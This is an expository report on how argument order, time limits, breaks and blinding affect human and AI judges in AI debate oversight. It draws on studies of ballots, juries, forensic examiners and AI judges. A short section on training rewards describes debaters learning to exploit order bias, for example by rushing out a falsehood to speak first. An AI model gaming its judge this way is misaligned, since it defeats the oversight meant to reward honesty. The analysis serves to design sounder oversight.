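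The table shows the chance of a correct majority for other panel sizes.

| Judges | All read truth first | All read truth second | Split, majority read truth first | Split, majority read truth second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 32% | – | – |
| 3 | 84% | 24% | 68% | 43% |
| 11 | 97% | 10% | 66% | 55% |
| 51 | over 99% | under 1% | 73% | 69% |

An even number of judges, split equally between the two orders, removes the remaining gap. With twelve judges and a coin toss to settle ties, the panel's verdict is right 60.3% of the time, whichever side is true.

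Splitting the panel helps accuracy here only because the average of $a$ and $b$ is above 50%. If it were below 50%, a larger split panel would be wrong more often. The benefit is also small when the average is barely above 50%. With the 63% and 41% from Liu and colleagues' full sample, a panel of 11 judges who all read the same order would be right 82% or 27% of the time, depending on the order, and a split panel would be right about 55% of the time.

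An organisation could instead keep one order and correct the votes statistically. In the 75% and 32% example, the second speaker is more likely to be right than the first if at least four of the 11 judges choose it. A panel that used this rule would be right about 60% of the time, the same as the split panel. But the organisation would first need good estimates of $a$ and $b$ for its judges and questions, which splitting the panel doesn't require. *DIAL* (2026), which estimates AI judges' order effects separately from how well they match human preferences, notes that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

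### Rotating names on ballots

Elections can also use one random order for every ballot or vary the order within a contest. For California's local elections, officials randomly draw the letters of the alphabet before each election, and every ballot lists the candidates in that order. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied more than 29,000 of these elections and found that being listed first raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The lottery gives no candidate a lasting advantage, but whoever is listed first in a given election still benefits. The same problem arises when all the judges on a panel read the arguments in one randomly chosen order.

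New York City's 1998 Democratic primary rotated the order of candidates' names so that each name came first in a nearly equal number of precincts. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that candidates did better when listed first than in the other positions in 71 of 79 contests. In seven contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.

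One of the seven was a primary for the US House of Representatives. Melinda Katz beat Anthony Weiner by 3,575 votes to 3,282 where her name came first on the ballot, but lost by 3,729 to 3,110 where his did. Weiner won the primary by fewer than 500 votes out of about 45,000. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won if her name had come first on every ballot.

Rotation did not necessarily change the result in all seven contests, because a fixed order changes the winner only if it lists first a candidate who would otherwise have narrowly lost. Meredith and Salant cite a study of 40 races in which the estimated advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin. The winner had been listed first in only five of them.

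Ballots are weak evidence about the size or direction of order effects in debates, because a list of names contains no arguments. The advantage in New York was about two points in the statewide contests and nearly four in contests for local party offices, where voters presumably knew less about the candidates. Koppell and Steen also describe a theory that people favour the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear one. If the same were true of arguments, a judge who listened to a debate might have the opposite bias from one who read it.

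Rotating candidate names creates practical problems in elections. Officials have to print several versions of the ballot, sample ballots no longer match the real ones, and Meredith and Salant mention voter confusion. Debate software avoids most of these problems because it can show each judge a different order. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar approach for elections in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, with names rotated from voter to voter.

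### Judges who make the same mistakes

A misleading debate misleads many judges at once. Liu and colleagues' judges, for instance, did far worse on the briefcase story than on the trophy story, though both had the same speaking order. The panel calculations leave this out because they assume that judges err independently once the order is fixed.

Suppose that half of all debates are clear, which raises accuracy by 20 points, and half are misleading, which lowers it by 20 points. In clear debates, $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 52%. In misleading ones, $a$ is 55% and $b$ is 12%. The overall averages are still 75% and 32%, but the errors of two judges who read the same order now have a correlation of about 0.2.

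A split panel of 11 is then right about 98% of the time in clear debates and 10% in misleading ones, for an average of 54%, about the same as a single judge. The split still nearly removes the advantage of speaking first, since accuracy is 56% when the extra judge reads the true side first and 52% otherwise. So splitting a panel is a fairly dependable way to treat the two sides equally, but any gain in accuracy depends on how independent the judges are.

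Repeated votes from one AI model can be even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates that the errors of repeated votes correlate at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

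Yang and colleagues predicted these small gains with a standard formula. If a single vote has accuracy $p$ and the correlation between errors is $\rho$, each question gets its own accuracy $q$, drawn from

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

When $\rho$ is close to 0, $q$ is nearly the same for every question, and voting helps if $p$ is above 50%. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the votes on any one question are almost all right or almost all wrong, and extra votes add nothing. On one of the two datasets, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for this formula.

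The main evidence on voting by human judges of AI debates comes from Carro and colleagues. After people had each judged a debate alone, the researchers combined them into 72 groups of three who had read about the same question. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

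Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, 58.6% of individuals were right after reading a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. But with 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is also consistent with no benefit from voting.

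No one has yet tested whether mixing orders within a human panel helps. Carro and colleagues could do so by forming some panels whose members all read the arguments in the same order and others whose members read them in different orders. If order matters, the mixed panels should side with whoever speaks first less often.

### Asking one AI judge twice, or two people once

An AI judge can read the arguments afresh in each order. The usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept the verdict if both readings agree and record a tie if they don't. The guide also suggests telling the judge to ignore the order or to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Those instructions might reduce the bias, but they don't show when the order changed the verdict, as reading both orders does.

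Treating a verdict as a tie if it changes when the arguments swap places can leave many debates undecided. With a correct background belief, Gemma-3-4B changed at least 65% of its verdicts after the swap. The remaining third or so would be right at most 85% of the time.

Stronger models produce fewer ties. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%.

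Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. In the *BayesJudge* tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preference on 142 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 68 pairs and whichever came first both times on 38, while the other 36 showed no clear pattern. Showing each pair twice in the same order would reveal how often a model's choice changes for reasons unrelated to order.

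Two orders are enough for a debate, but other judging tasks have many more. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order in which AI judges saw the possible scores on a marking scale. With ten readings per item, the judges' scores matched human ratings about as well with random orders as with perfectly balanced ones. Both methods mainly helped judges with a strong bias, and most of the improvement came within the first three to five orders. With only two readings of a debate, however, exact balance is worthwhile because two random orders will be the same half the time.

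A judge who reads a debate for the second time already knows both arguments and has probably chosen a side, so reversing the order mostly tests whether the judge will stick to the first verdict. A long delay between readings might help, but people can remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten the details.

The human equivalent is to have two people judge each debate, one in each order, and pass the case to someone else when they disagree. If judges are right 75% of the time in one order and 32% in the other, and their errors are independent, both are right in 24% of debates, both are wrong in 17%, and they disagree in 59%. When they agree, they are right 59% of the time. If a third judge who reads the arguments in a random order settles the disagreements, overall accuracy is 56%. If an expert who is right 90% of the time settles them, overall accuracy rises to 77%, but the expert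 has to hear more than half of all cases.

Two people who read the arguments in the same order would agree in 59% of debates, compared with 41% for two people who read them in opposite orders. They would seem more reliable, but they would be right in only 56% of the cases where they agreed. An organisation that treated agreement as a sign of quality might therefore stop using opposite orders, even though they do more to expose order bias.

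### The cost of measuring an order effect

An organisation can also use counterbalanced records to measure its judges' order effect, if some of the debates have known answers. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 780 judgments (390 per order), or about 143 hours of reading at the pace of Rahman and colleagues' judges. This would cost about $3,500 before bonuses at the rate Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 per person. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many judgments.

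Testing an AI judge takes fewer readings because its verdicts on the same debate can be compared across both orders. If 15% of verdicts change with the order, about 120 debates read in both orders would be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

Even when the correct answers are unknown, an organisation could measure how often judges choose the first speaker. If the order is random and the rate is well above or below 50%, position is affecting the verdicts. This would show whether there is an order effect for counterbalancing to address, though not how accurate the judges are.

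### Order bias in a training reward

When a verdict serves as a training reward, randomizing the order of arguments turns order bias into noise that weakens the signal. Suppose that a judge with no order bias is right 80% of the time, which gives the honest side an average advantage of 0.60 (its win rate minus its opponent's). Now suppose that speaking first triples a side's odds of winning, and speaking second cuts them to a third. The judge is then right 92% of the time when the honest side speaks first and 57% when it speaks second. With random order, the honest side's average advantage falls to 0.49. If the factor were ten instead of three, the advantage would fall to 0.26.

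Honesty still improves an advisor's chance of winning on average. In the 75% and 32% example, an honest advisor that argues first wins 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a dishonest one. An honest advisor that argues second wins 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a dishonest one. Honesty adds seven points to the win rate in either position. Developers who log the order can compare advisors that argued in the same position, so the 43-point difference between positions doesn't affect the comparison.

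With an order that isn't random, the position can matter more than the truth. If the true side speaks first in a share $f$ of debates, it wins

$$f a + (1-f)\,b$$

of the time. In the example, this falls below 50% when $f$ is less than about 42%. From then on, training rewards the false side more often than the true one. Debaters could bring this about if they can influence the order. For instance, if the software shows whichever argument arrives first, a debater could learn to write a quick falsehood instead of checking the facts.

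A fixed order also lets each debater specialise in speaking first or second. Randomising the order makes this harder, especially if the debaters write their arguments before the order is drawn. It cannot completely prevent specialisation in a sequential debate, because the second speaker can see that someone has already spoken.

Some debates have a natural order that developers can't reverse. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had to wait for the solver's solution, so all eight of the judge's votes came from the same order. Averaging them could reduce random variation but not order bias. In a symmetrical simultaneous debate, developers could collect four of the eight votes in each order, so that averaging could also reduce order bias.

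Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which the solver replied to the criticism, and found that the reply made up for a weaker judge. It may have helped because it answered bad objections, or partly because it gave the solver the last word. They could separate these effects by adding a version in which the solver speaks last but can only repeat its original solution. If that worked almost as well, much of the benefit would come from speaking last.

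## Time limits, session caps and breaks

Time-boxing might get rushed judges to read the second argument and help tired ones concentrate, which counterbalancing cannot do because it only evens out the effect of argument order. The term covers four measures that address different problems, and one of them, a maximum time per case, can make order effects worse.

| Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
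| Maximum time per case | A few slow cases hold up all the others |
| Minimum reading time per argument | The judge skims or skips one side |
| Word limit for debaters | One side wins by writing more, or the judge stops paying attention |
| Cap on session length, with breaks or rotation | Verdicts get worse over a long session |

### A maximum time per case

A short time limit can stop the judge from reaching the end of the debate. Suppose each side writes three 100-word speeches and the judge reads 240 words a minute. Reading the whole debate takes two and a half minutes. With a two-minute limit, the judge reads only 480 of the 600 words and never sees the closing speech, which always belongs to the side that spoke second.

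Time pressure can also strengthen primacy when people do see all the evidence. *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) proposed that people who are short of time settle on an early judgment and then overlook evidence against it. It tested this in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 teacher trainees. As Kruglanski reports in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), early information about a person influenced people's impressions more under time pressure, and less when they expected to account for their judgments. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) confirmed the theory in three more experiments, one of which varied time pressure.

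Forming an impression of a person is quite different from weighing two opposed arguments, so the effect may be larger or smaller in debates. In most of the mock trials, later evidence had more influence, and mild time pressure might only weaken that recency effect. But an organisation could not rely on the two effects cancelling out. It might not be able to detect the problem from judges' confidence either, because Kruglanski's book also describes research in which time pressure made people more confident.

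### Time pressure and AI advice

More recent experiments have studied how people use advice from an AI system under time pressure. These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate because there is only one advisor, but they show what people do with an AI's answer when they have little time to check it.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI prediction. The researchers reversed eight correct AI predictions, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to notice. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time with 25 seconds, though the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

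Participants had to wait until each time limit ran out before moving on, so the improvement might have come from making them look at the case for longer rather than from relieving time pressure.

In a larger experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues found no overall benefit from varying the time limit with the AI's confidence. People who had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. Extra time did not undo the influence of bad advice either. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time if they saw its prediction and 61.8% if they did not.

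Time pressure may make people stick to their own first answer as easily as to the AI's. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compare Rastogi and colleagues' result with an experiment by Cao and others, in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and were less likely to switch to it when they had less time. In both experiments, whatever came first had more influence when time was short. For a debate judge, what comes first could be the opening argument or an opinion held before the debate. Counterbalancing the order of the arguments evens out the first one's advantage but doesn't address the influence of a prior opinion.

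Experts are also affected. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture,

$$\text{final estimate} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{own earlier estimate}) + \beta_2\,(\text{AI estimate}).$$

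With the countdown, the weight on the AI estimate, $\beta_2$, rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = .017).

Some of this extra reliance may have been sensible, because the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI's help. Wrong advice turned a correct assessment into an incorrect one in 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues note that these mistakes were larger under time pressure (27.8 points on average, against 19.4), but there were only 19 such mistakes in each condition, so the difference could easily be chance.

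In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. The time limit made participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

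The limit also made people hurry more than they needed to. They spent about 30 seconds on each review without a limit and about 20 seconds with one, even though they could have used all 30. A visible countdown may therefore reduce reading time more than the limit requires.

These studies have conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI, but none gives a reason to expect better verdicts from a tight limit. If an organisation needs a time limit to keep cases moving, it should set one that almost nobody reaches in a trial run. When a judge runs out of time, the case should go to someone else, because a forced verdict is likely to be a guess or a first impression.

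A daily quota can create the same time pressure as a countdown. A judge with six debates and half an hour left has five minutes for each, whatever the official limit. Paying judges by the hour instead of by the verdict would at least remove the financial reason to rush.

### Minimum reading times and word limits

A minimum reading time keeps the judge from skipping a speech, and a word limit keeps one debater from taking up most of the judge's attention. Together they give the two sides similar exposure but do not ensure similar influence, because a judge who has already chosen a side can wait out the timer without reading the other side carefully.

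Both measures appear in experiments on AI debate. Liu and colleagues used countdowns for every judge, so their experiment cannot show whether the countdowns reduced the advantage of speaking first. If the 21.5-point gap between speaking orders was a real order effect, the countdowns did not prevent it.

The countdowns were also short. They allowed for reading at 600 words per minute, but Liu and colleagues later excluded anyone who read faster than 400. For a 700-word debate, the countdowns would total 70 seconds, while a reader at the 400-word limit would need 105. Countdowns based on 400 words per minute would have delayed the people whose answers were later discarded.

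A minimum screen time based on a speech's length equalises exposure only if the speeches are about equally long, because longer speeches get more time. A word limit is therefore useful too. Carro and colleagues chose their 100-word limit to help human judges stay attentive, but did not compare it with a longer limit or no limit.

The length of an argument may affect human judges. In Liu and colleagues' debates, making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by about 11 points, the largest estimate for any of their four rhetorical styles. This result was not statistically significant, and the wordier side also received an additional supporting reason, so length may not have been the cause. A strict length limit also has a drawback, since the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained sometimes lacked the space to explain a valid objection.

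Testing a minimum reading time as a remedy for order bias would take a large experiment. Researchers would need both speaking orders, each with and without the minimum, and would compare the order effect in the two conditions. With $n$ judges in each of the four groups and accuracy near 50%, the smallest change in the order effect that they could reliably detect is about

$$\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

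A test of whether a minimum time cuts the order effect from 20 points to 10 would need about 780 judges per group, or more than 3,100 in total. Until someone runs such a test, equal minimum times and word limits are reasonable precautions, mainly because they have little downside.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks help most clearly in monotonous monitoring tasks, where people watch for a rare signal that soon disappears. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, performance recovered after one-minute breaks between blocks of such a task. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* also describes rest breaks as effective for restoring performance during continuous monitoring.

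Inspection work is probably a better comparison, because a debate is still there after the judge looks away. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to about 20.

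The airport's software added images of weapons and other threats to randomly chosen bags, which showed what share of these threats each screener caught. In the longer sessions, this share stayed steady when the workload was low or average but fell over time when it was high, as screeners sped up. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar decline, from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes, when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

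However, Buser and colleagues let screeners stop early if they felt tired, and the longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Data from the later minutes therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt alert, which could hide some of the decline. A simulation from the same research group, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), compared 60 minutes of continuous screening with 20-minute periods separated by 10-minute breaks. Performance did not decline in either condition, but people who took breaks felt less distressed.

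In *Face matching in a long task* (2015), Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues tested whether breaks help people who repeatedly choose between two answers, as judges of a debate do. Students decided whether each of 1,000 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Accuracy on pairs showing different people fell from about 80% to about 50%, as the students increasingly answered "same". A five-minute break after every 200 pairs did not stop this decline, and accuracy was no better just after a break than just before it. In a second experiment, moving to another room at the same intervals did not help either.

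The decline may have had a cause that rest cannot fix. The students saw the same 200 pairs five times, and growing familiar with the faces may have made different people look more alike. Debate judging should be less monotonous, because a judge reads new material for several minutes per case, while the students made each decision in two to four seconds.

Radiologists who read mammograms have more control over their pace. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, their performance mostly improved as they worked through a batch, possibly because they could look at each image for as long as they needed.

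So breaks may do little for the accuracy of judges who set their own pace, though they are still worth having for comfort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation policies for people who oversee AI agents, but they base this on argument rather than test results. The students moved only to another room, which is a much smaller change than moving to a different kind of work.

A cap on session length might matter more for order effects than for overall accuracy. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* that students who had just sat a long exam showed stronger primacy than students who had not. The difference disappeared when the students knew they would be accountable for their judgments. If debate judges behave the same way, an organisation that measures order bias only in the morning will underestimate it for the rest of the day. Telling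 judges that they may have to explain any of their verdicts would be an easy addition to a cap.

### A schedule with check cases

Since nobody knows how quickly debate judges tire, an organisation should choose a moderate schedule and measure whether verdicts get worse. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per debate, so four debates would take about 44 minutes and fit in a 50-minute block.

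| Time | Debates | Check cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:50 | 1–4 | 2, in random places |
| 10:05–10:55 | 5–8 | None |
| 11:10–12:00 | 9–12 | None |
| 12:15–13:05 | 13–16 | 2, in random places |

The judge decides 16 debates in just over four hours. Twelve are real cases, about three per hour, and four are check cases, whose correct answers the organisation already knows. The check cases should look like the real ones, and the judge should not learn the results until the session ends, because feedback could hide a decline in performance by making the judge more alert or teaching them something.

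Putting the check cases in the first and last blocks makes a decline easier to detect. If accuracy falls steadily through the day, the gap between these blocks is one and a half times the gap between the two halves of the day. The number of verdicts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so this arrangement needs fewer than half as many as comparing the two halves.

One judge still produces too little data. In 20 working days, the judge would decide 40 early and 40 late check cases, enough to detect a fall of about 31 percentage points but not much less. Ten judges would decide 400 of each in the same period, enough to detect a fall of about 10 points. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, also notes that a decline over time may be easier to see in groups than in individuals.

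The ten judges could share a set of 80 check cases, with five judges seeing each case early in the day and the other five seeing it late. The early and late cases would then be equally difficult, and no judge would see the same case twice. In each group of five, about half the judges should read the true side first. This would also show whether order bias grows during the day, although only a large increase, of about 20 points, would be detectable.

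Even if judges become less accurate over the day, a shorter day is not always better. Suppose accuracy is 70% in the first block and 67%, 63% and 60% in the next three. Dropping the last block raises average accuracy from 65% to 66.7% but loses a quarter of the verdicts. That may be worthwhile if each verdict settles an important decision. In training, the last block may still be worth keeping, because verdicts that are right 60% of the time favour honest debaters on average, unless tired judges make mistakes that debaters can learn to exploit.

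The organisation can use the same records to test whether the breaks help. On a random half of the days, judges could work through the 16 debates without the three scheduled breaks. With ten judges over 20 days, comparing the late check cases on days with and without breaks would detect a benefit of about 14 points. Detecting a benefit of only a few points would take much longer.

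## Hiding the order and the source from the judge

Blind ordering means setting the order of the arguments without knowing which side is right, and hiding from the judge who spoke first, who the advisors are, or both. It can prevent biases that depend on this information, such as a preference for a familiar AI system. It cannot by itself remove primacy or recency effects, because the judge still has to read one of the two arguments first.

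### What to hide, and from whom

| Information | Hidden from | Bias this could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is right | Whoever sets the order | Giving one side the better position, deliberately or not |
| Which advisor wrote which text | The judge | Favouring a system for its reputation or its last result |
| Who spoke first | The judge | Beliefs about speaking order, such as expecting the opener to prove more |
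| How earlier judges voted | The judge | Following the majority |
| How many cases remain | The judge | Rushing to finish, or evening out the day's verdicts |

The first row is easy, because software can draw the order at random without access to the answer. The same software can do the job of a case manager in a forensic laboratory, one of the tools that *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) recommends. The case manager knows the background of a case and withholds the parts that are irrelevant to the examiner's task.

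Irrelevant information about a source can change what people think they see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They rated a face as more similar when they were told that the software had given it a high confidence score, or that the person had committed similar crimes, although both details were random. A confidence score beside an AI advisor's argument might bias a judge in the same way.

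Earlier verdicts can also influence experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who tended to abandon their own earlier matches when the context suggested that those matches were known errors. On a panel, copying an earlier verdict removes the benefit of having more judges. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the panel is right only 60% of the time, and it is always unanimous.

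Telling judges to ignore the order and source of advice is a poor substitute for hiding them. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 48 tests, with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors despite instructions to disregard it.

The argument for hiding the number of remaining cases is more speculative. The business school interviewers in Simonsohn and Gino's study seemed to even out their scores mostly towards the end of the day, which is harder to do without knowing which case is last. But judges also use the count to pace themselves, and a fixed finishing time would let them roughly estimate the count anyway.

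### One text still comes first

Even if the software removes the advisors' names and speaker labels from the debate about supersonic aircraft, the judge still reads one claim first, either that the government restricted an existing market or that policy was still exploratory. If that first impression affects how the judge reads the other text, it will do so whether or not the judge knows who wrote each text.

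The speaking order is hard to hide in a sequential debate. The second speaker answers the first speaker's opening, so the text shows who went first, and cutting every reference to that opening would remove much of the rebuttal. In a simultaneous debate, the openings contain no replies, so the judge cannot tell the order from them.

Careful thought may not solve the problem either. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) describes an experiment by Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch in which mock jurors heard prosecution and defence arguments, one before and one after watching an ambiguous police interrogation. Jurors who enjoyed hard thinking tended to side with the argument they heard first, while those who didn't enjoy it tended to side with the one they heard last. This result is somewhat at odds with the experiments in which people who expected to justify their verdict showed less primacy. It also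 suggests that two judges could have opposite biases on the same debate, and that hiding the labels would correct neither bias.

### Changing the way the judge reads

A side-by-side display shows both arguments at once, so the judge can check one claim against the other without relying on memory. Evidence from other comparison tasks gives little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, had 85 handwriting examiners judge whether signatures were genuine. The examiners were right 71.9% of the time when they saw the signatures together and 71.2% when they saw them one at a time. A small group of laypeople did slightly better when they saw the signatures one at a time (71.1%) than when they saw them together (69.6%).

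The researchers took the examiners' result as support for showing signatures together, but the difference has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The comparison was otherwise reasonably fair, since they counterbalanced the two formats across 16 sets of signatures.

Research on police line-ups is also divided. As Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures*, witnesses who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is absent. Laboratory studies mostly favoured showing one face at a time, but field studies either found no clear advantage or favoured showing the faces together. A debate judge should pick the better of two answers when one must be right, but needs a "neither" option if both advisors could be wrong.

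Showing texts together also replaces their order in time with their positions on the screen. In Merlino, Dahir and colleagues (2020), from the same handwriting project, examiners compared a doubtful signature with six genuine samples from the supposed writer. They were right 88.0% of the time when the doubtful signature was on the left and 87.9% when it was on the right.

The layout did affect where examiners looked, though. They looked at one of the known signatures about 16 times when it was next to the doubtful one and about 9 times when it was on the far side. They looked least, on average, at the two at the bottom. Neglecting part of a picture may be harmless when there are five similar ones, but a judge who neglects part of an argument could miss the decisive point. On election ballots, where voters can see every name at once, candidates still gained from being at the top. The software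 should therefore randomise which argument goes on the left.

#### Alternating point by point

Another format breaks both arguments into matching points and switches which side comes first at each point. Let $t$ be the advantage of being read first on a point, negative if judges favour what they read last, and let $w_i$ be the weight the judge gives to point $i$. Let $s_i$ be 1 if advisor A leads on that point and −1 if B does. A's net advantage from order is

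$$t\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

Suppose a debate has four points with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because the judge's attention fades. If A goes first on every point, its advantage is $t$. If A and B alternate going first, starting with A, then A keeps an advantage of $0.2t$ and also gets both the first and the last text of the debate. If the order of who goes first is A, B, B, A, the advantage cancels out, and A opens the debate while B closes it. A coin toss should still decide who opens.

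The order effects cancel only as far as the assumed weights are accurate. In the mock trial by Maegherman and colleagues, mixing the two sides' evidence did not shrink the order gap. A person or program also has to decide which points match, and could make a strong argument look weak by splitting it up. The format suits a debate about several separate facts better than one about a long chain of reasoning.

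#### Free movement and a locked vote

Letting judges move freely between the texts can still bias which one they read first, because they may start on the left or with the answer they already believe. Spottswood raises a similar objection to courts where the judge controls the order of evidence, because a judge with an early theory tends to look for evidence that confirms it. Free choice also spoils measurements of order effects, since judges who choose to read A first may differ from those who choose B. A compromise is to assign the first text at random and allow free movement afterwards.

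Locking the vote until the judge has marked every speech as read ensures that the judge has at least opened both sides' speeches, but the judge can still form an opinion halfway through. Liu and colleagues locked the vote this way, so if the gap they found between speaking orders was a real order effect, the lock did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. A form for recording these assessments would make judges consider the second argument more carefully, especially if they had to fill it in for both sides.

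### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners face a related problem when they compare a crime scene mark with a suspect's sample. If they study the suspect's fingerprint first, they may find its features in a blurred print where they would otherwise have seen nothing. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield. The paper also reports that the FBI Laboratory later put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

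*Linear sequential unmasking* turns that direction into a procedure. In the version that Dror and colleagues proposed, it works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the trace evidence, such as the print from the crime scene, without seeing the suspect's sample.
2. The examiner records an analysis and a level of confidence in each part of it. If many parts are uncertain, several examiners may analyse the trace independently and then agree on a reading.
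3. The examiner sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits. The laboratory might cap the number of changes, allow additions but not deletions, or require a blind review before anyone changes a confident judgment.

An earlier version allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that a record makes a biased change easier to spot but does not prevent it. A later, expanded version covers all the information in a case and puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. A pathologist, for example, would start with the body. Laboratories had little practical guidance on how to do this until researchers produced a worksheet, which CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions*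 (2025) describes.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, a dictionary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the method as a procedure that specifies the best order for examining documents, so it sets an order rather than hiding one. Forensic examiners have a reason to prefer a particular order, since their interpretation of the trace shouldn't depend on who the suspect is. A judge in a debate has no similar reason to read advisor A before advisor B.

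The method transfers better to material that both advisors share, such as a piece of code or a medical record. The judge could study it and write down an opinion before reading either argument. Asking for an opinion between the two arguments would be riskier, because giving a rating at that point roughly doubled the order gap in the Polish study of judges and lawyers. An early opinion is also of little use if the judge cannot understand the code at all.

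#### Does it work?

The most direct test of order gave the opposite of the expected result. In the 2020 article by Merlino and colleagues, examiners who saw the known signatures first were right 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% for those who saw the doubtful signature first. The researchers say every signature appeared in both orders, so differences in difficulty should not explain the gap.

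However, this did not test the full method. Examiners gave an opinion only after seeing everything, so they never committed to an analysis of the doubtful signature beforehand. They were also given no misleading information about the case. Seeing the known signatures first may teach an examiner what to look for. If so, losing that help would be a disadvantage of the recommended order, to be weighed against any bias the order prevents.

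The 2019 report from the same project included a format called sequential unmasking, in which known signatures appeared one after another beside the doubtful one. Examiners were right 74.8% of the time, about 3 points more than with a simultaneous display, but they spent over twice as long looking. Laypeople were right 61.0% of the time with sequential unmasking and 69.6% with the simultaneous display. The signatures differed between these formats, and the figures seem to include opinions given before people had seen all the samples, so they are weak evidence about which format is better.

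*Bias is persistent* tested whether delaying irrelevant information reduces its influence. Its 308 lay participants used a scoring tool to judge an offender's risk of committing another crime. Some received only relevant facts, while others also received irrelevant ones, either before or after using the tool. The irrelevant facts biased the final judgments about as much when they came after the tool as when they came before it.

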